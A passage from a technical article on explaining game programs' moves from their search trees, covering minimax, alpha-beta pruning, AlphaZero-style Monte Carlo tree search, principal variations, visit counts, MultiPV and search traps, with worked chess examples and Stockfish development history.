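# Explaining a program's move from its search tree: principal variations, visit counts and contrastive explanations

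## How game programs search, and what record they leave

Programs that play chess, Go, shogi and similar board games pick a move by looking ahead. The program tries a move, then a reply, then an answer to that reply, and scores the positions it reaches. The positions it examines and the moves connecting them form its search tree. The root of the tree is the current position on the board, and the leaves are the positions where the program stopped looking. Some planning software outside games works the same way. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) lists robotics, drug discovery and self-driving cars among the fields that have adopted one such method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

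A searching program uses its tree to choose a move, so the tree is the obvious place to look for an explanation. The program examines thousands or millions of possible continuations, whereas one that picks a move without looking ahead has none to show. How much these continuations can explain depends on how the search produced them and which ones are still in memory when someone asks for an explanation.

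### Minimax on a small tree

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which each player's gain is the other's loss. A program cannot count on the reply it would like to see, so it assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that hurts most. Minimax is this assumption applied at every level of the tree. Where the program is to move, a position is worth the highest value among the positions it can move to; where the opponent is to move, it is worth the lowest. At a leaf, the value is whatever number the program gives the position directly. If $f(n)$ is the value of position $n$, and $c$ runs over the positions one move further on, then

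$$f(n) = \begin{cases} \text{eval}(n) & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf} \\ \max_c f(c) & \text{if the program is to move} \\ \min_c f(c) & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program looks no further than those replies. Higher numbers are better for the program.

| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth of the move |
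|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −9 | 6 | −9 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −5 | −5 |

After A, the opponent's best choice is the second reply, A2, because 3 is the smallest of 5, 3 and 4, so A is worth 3. After B, the opponent plays B2, and B is worth −9, or about the loss of a queen on the usual chess scale, where a pawn counts 1. After C, the opponent plays C3, and C is worth −5. The program takes the largest of 3, −9 and −5 and plays A. The largest number in the tree, 6, comes after B and doesn't affect the choice, because the opponent has no reason to allow it. B2 is a refutation of B, meaning a reply that shows a move to be no better than one already found.

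In tic-tac-toe, a program can get its leaf numbers by following every line to the end of the game and recording a win, a loss or a draw. Chess has far too many lines for that. In *Research & Re-search*, a thesis on game-tree search, Plaat (1996) calculated how far ahead a machine could search if it evaluated a million positions a second, which was fast for the time. At tournament speed, it could evaluate about 180 million positions for each move it played. With about 35 legal moves in a position, searching five moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means evaluating 53 million positions, and searching six means 1.8 billion. Plain minimax would therefore stop at a depth of five or six.

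So the program stops early and estimates the position's value without searching further. This estimate is called the evaluation. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Neural networks now usually compute the evaluation. Either way it is an estimate, but minimax treats it as exact. If the position after A2 were really worth −10, A would be the worst of the three moves, and the table would not show it. Such errors are most likely in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when a count of material is briefly meaningless, so engines commonly keep searching until the captures run out before they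 evaluate.

Full minimax also visits many leaves unnecessarily. Alpha-beta search, the method behind Stockfish and the strongest chess programs for at least four decades before 2017, skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. If A is worth 3 and one reply to B leads to −9, the engine doesn't need to examine the remaining reply to B. The search then gives only an upper bound for B, which is worth at most −9, and the unexamined part is called a cut branch. Plaat calculates that, in the best case, this lets a program search twice as deep for the same effort. Real engines also drop or shorten branches using rules of thumb, such as the assumption that passing the turn would be worse than any legal move. These rules are usually right, but unlike alpha-beta, they don't guarantee that the skipped branches couldn't change the choice.

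### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds its tree more selectively. In their matches it searched 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero chooses which moves to explore with the help of a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. For a given position, the network returns a probability for every legal move and one number for the position as a whole. The probability is the move's prior, the share of the search that the network proposes for it before any search has been done. The number is the evaluation, which in AlphaZero estimates the final result on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

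The search consists of many simulations. Each one is a trip from the root down to the edge of the tree and back, in four steps:

1. *Selection.* From the root, the program follows moves through positions that are already in the tree. At each position it favours moves with good results so far, a high prior and few earlier visits, and a formula weighs these against one another.
2. *Expansion.* When the path runs out of the tree, the program adds the new position. Every legal move there starts with zero visits, zero value and the prior that the network gives it.
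3. *Evaluation.* The same run of the network supplies the evaluation $v$ of the new position. Many earlier programs of this family played a quick game to the end at this point and used the result; AlphaZero does without.
4. *Backing up.* The program goes back along the path to the root. For each move on it, the visit count $N$ rises by one, $v$ goes into a running total $W$, and the value estimate becomes the average, $Q = W/N$. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of $v$ has to match the player who made the move.

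Authors divide the search into steps differently. *AlphaViT* (2024), which describes a program for several board games that uses AlphaZero's search, treats expansion and evaluation as one step because one run of the network does both. It counts playing the move as the fourth step.

After the simulations (AlphaZero used 800 per move in training), the program plays the move at the root with the most visits. In training, it instead picks moves with probability proportional to their visits, for variety. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero's search the same way. The network's move probabilities guide the search, the network evaluates the leaves, and the visit counts at the root are the output.

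Prior, evaluation and value estimate are easy to confuse, and explanations often depend on the difference. The program assigns a prior to a move before searching it. An evaluation applies to a single position and involves no lookahead. A value estimate applies to a move and combines the results of all simulations through it. After one visit, the value estimate equals the network's evaluation of the next position, but after a thousand visits that evaluation is only one of the thousand results combined.

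An average also differs from a minimax value. If the example's numbers are divided by ten to fit AlphaZero's scale, and three simulations pass through B and reach each reply once (not counting the earlier simulation that added B to the tree), they return 0.2, −0.9 and 0.6. Their average is about −0.03, which looks like a level game, whereas the minimax value of B is −0.9. The gap closes only as the search continues, because the selection step favours moves that are good for the opponent at the opponent's turn, so more and more simulations reach B2 and pull the average down. Silver and colleagues still defend averaging. They argue that a neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out in a big subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest of them up to the root. Their match results are consistent with this argument, but do not separate the effect of averaging from the effects of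 everything else that was new in AlphaZero.

### What stays in memory

AlphaZero-type programs store only a few numbers for each move in the search tree. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of a chess-playing AlphaZero, lists four for each move from each position: visit count, total value, mean value and prior. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the search of MuZero, a successor that plans with a learned model of the game. MuZero's network computes the priors once, when a position enters the tree, and they stay fixed. A move's visit count and values change with every simulation that includes it. The four numbers don't include the network's evaluation of a position, which the search adds to the total value and so includes in the mean.

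An alpha-beta engine keeps a much patchier record, mainly in its transposition table. Programmers first added the table so that an engine reaching the same position by two routes would search it only once. Plaat observes that by 1996 programs were in effect using it to store the search tree, or as much of the tree as would fit. Each entry holds the best move found in a position and what the search established about the position's value, which is often only an upper or lower bound. An entry could in principle hold both bounds, but most programs store only one.

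| Stored item | AlphaZero-type program | Alpha-beta engine |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | All legal moves from each expanded position | The best move found in each stored position |
| Visit counts | One per move | None |
| Value estimates | One per move, an average | One per stored position, where the search settled it |
| Priors | One per move | None |
| Bounds | Normally none | Usually one per position, "at most" or "at least" |

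Neither kind of program normally keeps the history of the search. If the three simulations through B reach the replies in the order B1, B3, B2, the estimate for B climbs from 0.2 to 0.4 and then falls to −0.03. In the order B2, B3, B1, it starts at −0.9, rises to −0.15 and ends at the same −0.03. Both orders leave identical stored numbers, so somebody who inspects the tree afterwards can see that B2 is bad for the program, but not whether B was the favourite until the search reached B2 or looked poor from the start. This history matters because "it looked good until this reply turned up" is the sort of thing a chess teacher would tell a pupil. Baier and Kaisers count explanations of where a search "changed its mind" among the open problems of their field. A developer could log every simulation, though this would use more memory. Running the search again is a poor substitute because, as they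 point out, two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem can build different trees and even choose different moves.

Game programs also lose other parts of the search record. AlphaZero's search follows that of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which, after playing a move, kept the branch below that move for its next search and discarded the rest of the tree. The discarded part contains all the rejected moves, so unless someone saves a copy first, the information needed to answer "why not B?" is lost once the program plays A. An alpha-beta engine may never have recorded the replies it skipped. Such engines also search to depth one, then depth two and so on, and each deeper pass overwrites the results of the previous one.

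### Three kinds of explanation

There are three main ways to turn the record a search leaves into an explanation. The principal variation is the line of play that follows if both sides make the moves the search rates best; in the example it is A followed by A2, with a value of 3. Visit counts show how the program divided its simulations among the moves, say 600 out of 800 on A. A contrastive explanation answers "why this move and not that one?" by comparing the chosen move with a rejected one, called the foil. For example, the program did not play B because it would lose a queen after B2.

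Baier and Kaisers built a tool that offers all three for the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough. They describe explaining a decision as two operations. Tree simplification picks out the few positions and moves worth showing, and subtree summarization condenses everything below them, for example into the share of simulations in which a certain piece survives. Both deliberately discard information, because nobody can read through thousands of simulated games. Baier and Kaisers had not yet tested with users which explanations help, and they left open what an optimal explanation would be.

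That leaves a good deal of freedom in what to show, and even the nine-leaf tree can be described misleadingly. "B can lead to a position worth 6, more than any other move offers" is true, but it favours a blunder. "A can lead to 5, while C can lead to −5" is also true and happens to support the right move, but it compares the best case for A with the worst case for C. That makes the gap ten points, when the gap between their minimax values is eight. Every number in both sentences comes from the search, so a reader cannot tell by checking the numbers whether an explanation reports the search that produced the move or only a selection that favours the move. The reader also needs the rest of the tree, or at least the rule used to choose what to leave out.

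## The principal variation: what one line of play says

The principal variation, A followed by A2 in the nine-leaf example, runs from the root to a leaf by way of the best-rated move at every position. In a minimax tree the value stays the same all the way along this path. If $n_0$ is the root and $n_1, \dots, n_k$ are the positions on the line, then

$$f(n_0) = f(n_1) = \dots = f(n_k) = \text{eval}(n_k)$$

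The line therefore leads to the position that the program's score comes from, which in the example is the one after A2. A chess player can set up that position on a board and judge whether they agree with its score.

Chess engines send the principal variation to the screen through a common protocol, UCI. *Extension of the UCI protocol* (Meyer-Kahlen, 2004) defines this line as "the best line found". An engine sends a new line whenever it finds a better one, so a viewer may see a dozen during one search.

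### Prediction, plan and proof

The opponent's moves in the line are the ones the program rates best for the opponent, and a human may well play something else. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) mentions two programs, Maia and Allie, trained to predict the move a player of a given skill would choose. An ordinary engine has no model of human play. Baier and Kaisers introduce the line in their tool as the moves "considered most likely", which is accurate only for an opponent who chooses moves the way the search does.

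The program isn't committed to its own moves in the line either. It searches again after the opponent replies, and it may abandon the rest of the line even if the opponent has followed it so far. Only the expected reply has a practical use, since many engines search the position after it while the opponent's clock is running. Until April 2026, Stockfish could report an expected reply that differed from the second move of the last line it had shown. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1830*, lists four causes. In one, the engine took a reply from its table of stored positions even though its chosen move had already ended the game in a draw.

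The line is not enough to prove that A is the best move. Showing that A is worth at least 3 requires checking all three replies to it, and the line gives only one. The proof also needs refutations of B and C.

A line can also look like a principal variation without coming from a search tree. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a language model that plays chess and writes an explanation of its move that includes a predicted principal variation. The model generates that line as text, so there may be no tree to check it against.

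### How a program obtains the line

An alpha-beta engine can build the line on the way back up the tree. Whenever it finds a new best move in a position, it records that move, followed by the best line from the position the move leads to. In the example, the engine first tries A1 (worth 5) and records "A1". A2 (worth 3) is better for the opponent, so the engine replaces "A1" with "A2". A3 (worth 4) changes nothing. The engine returns the value 3 and the line "A2" to the root, where it adds A to the front of the line. B and C are worth less than 3, so the line remains "A, A2".

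Chess Programming Wiki's *Triangular PVTable* describes the usual storage for this, an array that is triangular because positions further from the root have shorter lines below them. A search $N$ half-moves deep needs room for $\tfrac{1}{2}N(N+1)$ moves, or 210 for a depth of 20. (A half-move is one player's move.)

Many programmers have dropped this array and instead read the line from the transposition table, which the engine keeps anyway. The engine looks up the stored best move for the root, plays it, looks up the next position, and continues until it finds no entry. This takes almost no extra work, but entries from the rest of the search go into the same table and can overwrite the ones needed to rebuild the line. Vining, who wrote an engine, reports in *How to collect PV* that the resulting line is usually too short.

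In Monte Carlo tree search, the program finds the principal variation by starting at the root and following the most visited move at each step until it reaches a position with no visited moves. Outside training, it also plays the most visited move at the root, so the line always begins with the move played. The score shown beside the line is an average that includes all the simulations that left the line after the first move. If a chess player finds that the line's last position is overrated, that casts hardly any doubt on this average, but it casts direct doubt on a minimax score, which is the evaluation of that position.

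The line also affects the search. An alpha-beta engine normally starts each deeper pass with the principal variation from the previous one. In March 2026, the Stockfish developers also switched off two of the engine's shortcuts in positions on the previous line (ZlomenyMesic, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949*). The engine therefore searches these positions more carefully than other positions, so it has weaker evidence about the moves it rejects than about the line.

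### Why the later moves deserve less trust

Suppose an AlphaZero-type program has run 13,000 simulations. The visits along its principal variation might look like this (the figures are invented, but the steady fall is typical):

| Move in the line | Visits | Visits to the closest rival in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (program) | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 (opponent) | 6,200 | 2,100 |
| 3 (program) | 3,500 | 1,400 |
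| 4 (opponent) | 1,700 | 900 |
| 5 (program) | 800 | 450 |
| 6 (opponent) | 340 | 210 |
| 7 (program) | 130 | 95 |
| 8 (opponent) | 45 | 38 |
| 9 (program) | 14 | 12 |
| 10 (opponent) | 4 | 3 |

The first move leads by 8,500 visits, and overturning that lead would take thousands more simulations. The opponent's reply is also fairly unlikely to change, with 6,200 visits against 2,100 for its rival. At the sixth move the lead is down to 130 visits, which a modest amount of extra search could reverse. The ninth move is close to a tie, and the tenth would be different if a single simulation had gone to its rival instead.

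The choice of the tenth move rests mostly on the network's priors. Fourteen simulations passed through the ninth move, but the first only added the new position to the tree, which left 13 to try replies. Four of those went to the tenth move and three to its closest rival, so the other six tried at most six other moves. In a position with 35 legal moves, at least 27 replies got no simulations, largely because the network gave them low priors. One of those could be a winning capture. The value estimate of the tenth move is an average of only four evaluations.

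The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of results in it. If single evaluations scatter by about 0.5 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, the uncertainty is roughly 0.005 for the first move and 0.25 for the tenth. The figure for the first move is too low, because the evaluations in one tree are not independent. A network that misjudges a certain type of endgame will repeat the mistake in thousands of simulations, and averaging won't remove it.

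The whole line is also less certain than any single move in it. If a longer search had a 90% chance of confirming each of ten moves, it would confirm the whole line only about 35% of the time. The line also shows very little of the search that produced it. Of the 10,000 simulations behind the first move, four followed the line to the end.

Baier and Kaisers similarly note that the few simulations at the bottom of the tree produce "typically highly uncertain expectations". Their tool has a setting for how many moves of the line to show. It also lists rival moves beside the line and puts confidence intervals into plain words, for instance that a second reply could very well be equal to the first. Given the figures above, that wording would be useful from about the sixth move on.

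Later moves in an alpha-beta line also have less search behind them, although the engine has no visit counts to show it. In a search of 20 half-moves, the first move has 19 half-moves of lookahead behind it, the tenth has ten, and the last has only an evaluation and whatever captures follow. These figures are nominal, because Stockfish's developers explain in their FAQ that the engine drops or shortens most branches and extends others well past the stated depth. By their measure, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50. In *Cache over-writing and PV's*, the forum user bob quotes an exchange that includes the advice not to put much trust in the second half of a long line from any engine. Bhaskar and colleagues are more generous and write that, given enough search, modern engine lines "can be treated as oracle". That may be a fair working assumption for the first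 few moves, but the end of a line has the least search behind it, however long the engine runs.

### Lines that stop early or do not fit their score

Sometimes the line is shorter than the search behind its score. When an engine accepts a stored value from its transposition table instead of searching the position again, it has no moves to go with that value, so the line breaks off there. The Stockfish developer mcostalba recalls in *Natural TB* that the engine used to do this along the principal variation. The developers stopped because it truncated the lines, and the change did not weaken the engine's play. In an extreme case, discussed in an exchange that bob quotes, the engine reported mate in 24 but the line broke off at the fourth half-move, leaving out more than forty half-moves of the supposed mate.

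Reading a line from the table can cause a different fault. The entries may come from different passes of the search, so the engine may join a first move from a deep pass to a reply from a shallow one. Each move was the best in its position when the engine stored it, but the position at the end of the line may not have the score shown on the screen.

Such faults are hard to spot in an ordinary position, where nobody knows how long the line should be, but easier to spot in a mate. A line scored as mate in five must contain nine half-moves and end in checkmate, and a short script can check both. In 2024 the Stockfish developers repaired a series of these faults. Shahin (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240117-1712*, describes searches that ran out of time and reported a checkmate before the engine had looked at replies that might delay or refute it. VandeVondele (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240601-1804*,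 stopped the engine from returning certain unproven mate scores from its stored positions.

Endgame tables store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left, commonly up to six or seven. When the search reaches such a position, it looks up the result and doesn't need to work out how to win, so the moves shown after that point could even throw the win away. Next Chess Move's *Correct and extend PV lines with decisive TB score* gives the developers' July 2024 account of how they fixed this. Before showing the line, the engine checks it against the tables and cuts it at the first move that changes the result. If it has time, it then adds moves from the tables until checkmate. In a test on 6,555 positions with six-piece tables, every line passed the check.

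The Stockfish team announced the outcome in the release notes for version 17. Lines with a mate score and lines with a winning table score now both run to checkmate. A line with a mate score is the best variation the engine knows, while the moves in a line with a table score merely keep the win. The developers call these moves an illustration of how the game can be won and don't claim that the mate is the shortest. This confused some users. In the November 2024 forum thread *Problem with Syzygy bases*, syzygy (2024) remarked that it was strange to see a line end in mate when the engine had not reported a mate score.

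The repaired line describes the position more accurately, since the added moves do win, but it is a less faithful account of the search. The engine adds those moves after the search ends, so they did not influence its choice, and nothing on the screen marks where the searched moves end and the moves from the tables begin.

### A forced mate, a quiet position and a horizon

A single line amounts to a proof when the opponent's replies are all forced and the line ends in checkmate. Suppose White has a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black's king is on h8, boxed in by its own pawns on g7 and h7, and Black's only other piece is a rook on f8. White moves the queen to g8, giving check. The knight protects the queen, so the king cannot take it, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with the rook. White then moves the knight to f7, which is checkmate. A reader can check from these three half-moves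 that Black's reply was forced and that the last position is mate. White needs only one way to win, so the reader can ignore White's alternatives and needs nothing else from the search.

If Black had a second legal reply, the same three half-moves would no longer be enough to show that Black loses by force. The engine's score would still mean that every defence loses, but the line would show only one of them, usually the one that lasts longest. A reader who wonders about the other defence would have to ask the engine for it separately.

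A quiet position is at the other extreme. Suppose four moves have scores of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.18 pawns. In Stockfish's current scale, an advantage of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, so differences of a hundredth or two are tiny. The next pass of the search may well rank another move first and replace the entire line. With three roughly equal moves at each of ten steps, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ lines of about equal merit, and the engine displays one. A commentator who concludes from that line that the program intends to bring its knight to e5 on the sixth move is reading far too much into it. The score can change much less than the moves do, since all these lines lead to roughly the same evaluation.

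A line can also stop just before something decisive happens. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. The program cannot detect an event beyond its search depth, so it may choose moves that only delay the event past that depth. Suppose the program's bishop is trapped, and the opponent needs one move to attack it and another to take it. The program searches four half-moves and counts material, with 3 points for a bishop and 1 for a pawn.

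- After a quiet move, the opponent attacks the bishop, the program makes some other move, and the opponent takes the bishop. The score is −3.
- If the program instead pushes a pawn to attack the enemy queen, the opponent has to take the pawn first. The program makes some other move, and the opponent attacks the bishop. The four half-moves are over, the bishop is still on the board, and the score is −1.

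The program pushes the pawn. Two half-moves later the opponent takes the bishop anyway, and the program is down 4 points instead of 3. Extending the search through captures doesn't help here, because at the end of the second line it is the program's turn and it has nothing to capture, so the search stops with the bishop still on the board.

The principal variation is an accurate record of this search, since every move in it is legal and −1 is the score the program used. But a reader who compares the two lines will wrongly conclude that the pawn move saves the bishop. A line that breaks off because of a stored position looks the same on the screen, although in that case the engine did search further. To tell the two cases apart, a reader can start a new search from the last position, or let the original search run two half-moves deeper and see whether the score falls.

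### Several lines at once

Most engines can show more than one line through an option called MultiPV. A setting of 3 gives the three best first moves, each with its own score and principal variation. Stockfish searches for the best move, then for the best of the remaining moves, and so on, before it goes one level deeper.

MultiPV mainly shows the reader how far apart the moves' scores are. In the quiet position above, four lines within 0.03 of each other would show that the choice hardly mattered. In the forced mate, the second line would show how much White loses by missing the queen move. But MultiPV only adds alternatives to the program's first move. Each line still contains only one opponent reply per turn, so the reader learns nothing new about other defences.

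Calculating extra lines makes an alpha-beta engine play much worse. *Useful data*, a page from Stockfish's wiki, gives results for Stockfish 15.1 with a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and the last column converts each Elo difference into the share of points the engine should score against a copy of itself that calculates only one line.

| Lines shown | Change in strength (Elo) | Expected score |
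|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −97 | 36% |
| 3 | −157 | 29% |
| 4 | −199 | 24% |
| 5 | −235 | 21% |

The loss comes from limited time, which the engine has to divide among the lines. When the developers fixed the depth at 18 half-moves and let the engine take as long as it needed, searching for two lines made it 46 points stronger and searching for five made it 64 points stronger. Presumably the work on the other moves leaves useful results in the transposition table. The FAQ recommends a setting of 1 for anyone who wants the best move in limited time.

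If an engine computes one line when choosing a move and five lines afterwards to explain it, the explanation comes from a different search. That search may rank the moves differently, so its lines are better evidence about the position than about why the engine chose its move.

The lower lines have also been less reliable than the top one. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260609-1736*, reports that Stockfish could send an old score with a newer line when it had only partly searched a move. His change was meant to guarantee complete mates in every line. Five days later he corrected it in *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758*, because a search that stopped midway could still leave loss scores that looked exact on moves it had not fully examined. Stockfish now marks those scores as bounds.

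Monte Carlo tree search needs no comparable extra computation, since the tree already holds statistics for every move at the root. In *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, a forum discussion of a network for the AlphaZero-style engine Leela Chess Zero, Mcgowan (2025) points out that the option just makes the program print more moves. The extra lines come from the same search that chose the move, but they are based on fewer visits. In the earlier table, the second line would start from 1,500 visits instead of 10,000, so it would sooner reach moves with only a handful of visits.

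## Cut branches, and what a full justification would contain

A principal variation contains none of the moves the program rejected at the root. An alpha-beta engine often has little to report about those moves, because it stops searching each one as soon as it finds that the move cannot beat the best so far.

### Alpha-beta on the example tree

During the search, the engine keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the value the program is already sure of getting, and beta is the value to which the opponent can already hold it. At the root nothing is certain yet, so alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. In the nine-leaf example, the engine takes the moves and replies in the order given:

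1. *Move A.* The three replies are worth 5, 3 and 4. The opponent would choose A2, so A is worth exactly 3, and alpha rises to 3.
2. *Move B.* B1 is worth 2. The opponent can always choose B1, so B is worth at most 2 and cannot beat A. The engine skips B2 and B3.
3. *Move C.* C1 is worth 4, so C might still be better than A. C2 is worth 3, so C is worth at most 3 and can only tie. The engine skips C3.

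| Move | Replies examined | What the search establishes | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1, A2, A3 | exactly 3 | 3 |
| B | B1 | at most 2 | −9 |
| C | C1, C2 | at most 3 | −5 |

The engine plays A after evaluating six of the nine leaves. Full minimax would have made the same choice. Alpha-beta's cuts are sound because pruning those branches does not change the backed-up value (Beal, 1999, *The Nature of Minimax Search*).

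But the engine no longer has the reasons against B and C. It never evaluated B2, the reply that costs a queen, so "The program did not play B because it would lose a queen" is true of the position but unfaithful to this search. The engine rejected B because of B1, which makes B only a point worse than A. As for C, C3 is worth −5, but the engine's record would be the same if C3 were worth 10, which would make C exactly as good as A.

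An interface that left out the words "exactly" and "at most" would show these numbers as 3, 2 and 3, suggesting that the choice hardly matters. The real gaps are 12 points for B and 8 for C.

The order of the search also affects what the engine can report. If it tried B2 first, it would record that B is worth at most −9. If it examined B before A, it would have nothing to compare B with, so it would look at all three replies and find the exact value, −9, but the search would take eight evaluations instead of six. Programmers choose the order for speed, and how much an engine can report about a bad move is largely a side effect of that choice.

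Plaat distinguishes three kinds of alpha-beta search result. A result between alpha and beta is the exact minimax value of the position. A result at or below alpha is an upper bound on that value, and one at or above beta is a lower bound. The example is too shallow to produce a lower bound. With one more half-move of depth, the engine might find a continuation worth 4 for the program after A3. A3 would then be worth at least 4, and the opponent, who can limit the program to 3 with A2, would have no reason to play it, so the engine could skip the program's other continuations after A3.

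Modern engines produce even more bounds and fewer exact values. They usually search the first move in a position normally and the others with a null window, with alpha and beta set so close together that no value fits between them. The search can then only show whether a move beats the current best. If it does, the engine searches it again to find out by how much. Plaat explains that this works well because, in a search of six half-moves with ideal move order, only the seven positions on the principal variation need an exact value, and a bound is enough for the rest.

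### The two halves of a proof

Showing that the root of the example is worth exactly 3 requires separate evidence that it is worth at least 3 and that it is worth at most 3. Plaat describes this evidence as a solution tree, which is a strategy for one of the players. The tree contains one move at each position where that player is to move and every legal move at each position where the opponent is to move.

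The program's strategy in the example is to play A, so its solution tree contains A and all three replies, worth 5, 3 and 4. The lowest of these is 3, which proves that the program can get at least 3. The opponent's strategy needs one answer to each of the program's moves, for instance A2, B1 and C2, worth 3, 2 and 3. The program can get no more than the highest of these, which is also 3. The two trees share the leaf after A2, and the path to that leaf is the principal variation. Together the trees have five leaves, but the engine evaluated a sixth because it tried C1 before C2, and C1 does not refute C.

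Knuth and Moore proved in 1975 that every algorithm has to search at least such a minimal tree to find the minimax value. Its size is easy to work out if every position has $b$ legal moves and the search stops after $d$ half-moves. The program moves first, so it has $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ turns and the opponent has $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor$. (The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down.) The program's strategy branches only at the opponent's turns, which gives $b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ leaves. The opponent's strategy branches only at the program's turns, which gives $b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$. One leaf belongs to both, so the total is

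$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

For chess, with about 35 legal moves in a position, the numbers are:

| Half-moves | Leaves for "at least" | Leaves for "at most" | Minimal tree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 2,449 | 1,500,625 |
| 5 | 1,225 | 42,875 | 44,099 | 52,521,875 |
| 6 | 42,875 | 42,875 | 85,749 | 1,838,265,625 |

At six half-moves, a full justification has 85,749 endpoints, and the principal variation shows one of them. A reader who spent one second on each would need almost 24 hours. At five half-moves, the program has three turns and the opponent two, so showing that nothing better was available takes 35 times as many endpoints as showing that the chosen move is as good as its score indicates.

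Someone who only wants to know whether the program chose the right move can leave out a small part of this. Of the 42,875 leaves in the opponent's strategy at six half-moves, 1,225 lie below the chosen move. They show that the move is worth no more than its score, which doesn't affect the choice. Without them, except for the shared leaf, the justification still has 84,525 leaves. Nearly half of those, 41,650, lie below the 34 rejected moves, which the principal variation does not mention.

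Justifying a forced mate requires only the "at least" half, because no outcome is worth more than a win. In the earlier queen sacrifice, that half is a single line because Black's reply is forced.

Real game trees are less regular than the formula assumes, because different move orders can lead to the same position and some lines end early. Plaat estimated that the smallest proof is smaller than alpha-beta's best case by a factor of at least 1.25 in chess and 2 in checkers. Even the smallest proof depends on the accuracy of the evaluations at its leaves.

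### Cuts without a guarantee

For 20 half-moves, the formula gives about 5.5 quadrillion leaves. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish's speed in its matches against AlphaZero, evaluating them would take about two and a half years. Repeated positions reduce the number, but engines reach a nominal depth of 20 in seconds mainly because they also drop or shorten branches without proof that they are irrelevant.

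Beal separates these shortcuts from alpha-beta using the idea of a search envelope, the boundary at which the search stops and evaluates. Alpha-beta skips positions inside a given envelope without changing the result. A shortcut that moves the envelope can change the result, and therefore the choice of move.

One such shortcut is null-move pruning. The engine lets the player whose turn it is pass, then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If that player still does well enough that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine drops the branch, assuming that some real move is at least as good as passing. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move.

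Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d6, and Black has only a king on d8. White wins by pushing the pawn to d7. Black's only legal move is then king to c7, after which White plays king to e7 and queens the pawn on the next move. If Black could pass after the pawn push, White would have to abandon the pawn or give stalemate. An engine that applied null-move pruning here would score the position as at least a draw for Black and underrate the only winning move, so engines commonly switch the rule off when the player to move has only a king and pawns. Plaat adds that null moves do not work at all in checkers or Othello.

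Late-move reductions depend on move order. The engine sorts moves by how promising they look, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If a later move scores unexpectedly well, the engine searches it again at full depth. It passes over a quiet move or a sacrifice whose benefit appears just beyond the reduced depth, because the shallower search stops before reaching that benefit.

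Futility pruning applies near the search's depth limit. If the evaluation is five pawns below what the engine can already get elsewhere, and the engine assumes a quiet move can improve it by at most two pawns, it skips all the quiet moves. Engines apply the same rule a few half-moves earlier with a larger margin, where it can skip a quiet move that attacks two pieces at once or prepares a mate.

In practice these rules improve play, because an engine can use the time it saves to search other lines more deeply. Beal argues that null moves give bounds that are more reliable than the evaluations behind them. But it is hard to know in advance which moves are safe to drop. Plaat traces the problem to Bernstein's program of about 1957, which considered only the seven moves that looked best in each position. By 1973 computers were fast enough for Chess 4.0 to succeed by searching every move to a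 fixed depth. In the 1990s selective programs on ordinary personal computers were competitive with massively parallel machines.

The resulting bounds are hard to use in an explanation because they look alike. A transposition table entry records whether a bound is "at most" or "at least", but normally not whether it depends on a null move or a reduced search. "B is worth at most 2" might therefore mean either that the engine examined everything needed to prove it to a stated depth, or that a rule of thumb removed the one continuation that makes B good.

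### Traps in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search makes no cuts of this kind, but it can miss a short forced loss by running too few simulations of the right replies. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a search trap if the player who has just moved into it faces a forced loss. The trap's level is the number of half-moves the opponent needs to win. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player answers, and the opponent wins whatever the answer. A minimax search that examines every move will always find the trap if it searches one half-move deeper than the trap's level.

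Among positions taken from 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of those reached after 47 half-moves contained a move that would lead into a trap of level 5 or less. Such abrupt endings are very unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory over the whole board and not on the fate of one piece.

They then tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search from 2006, on chess positions with a trap. They let it examine about as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. Its estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the correct estimate for the trap move is −1.

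| Level of trap | UCT's estimate for its own best move | Its estimate for minimax's best move | Its estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

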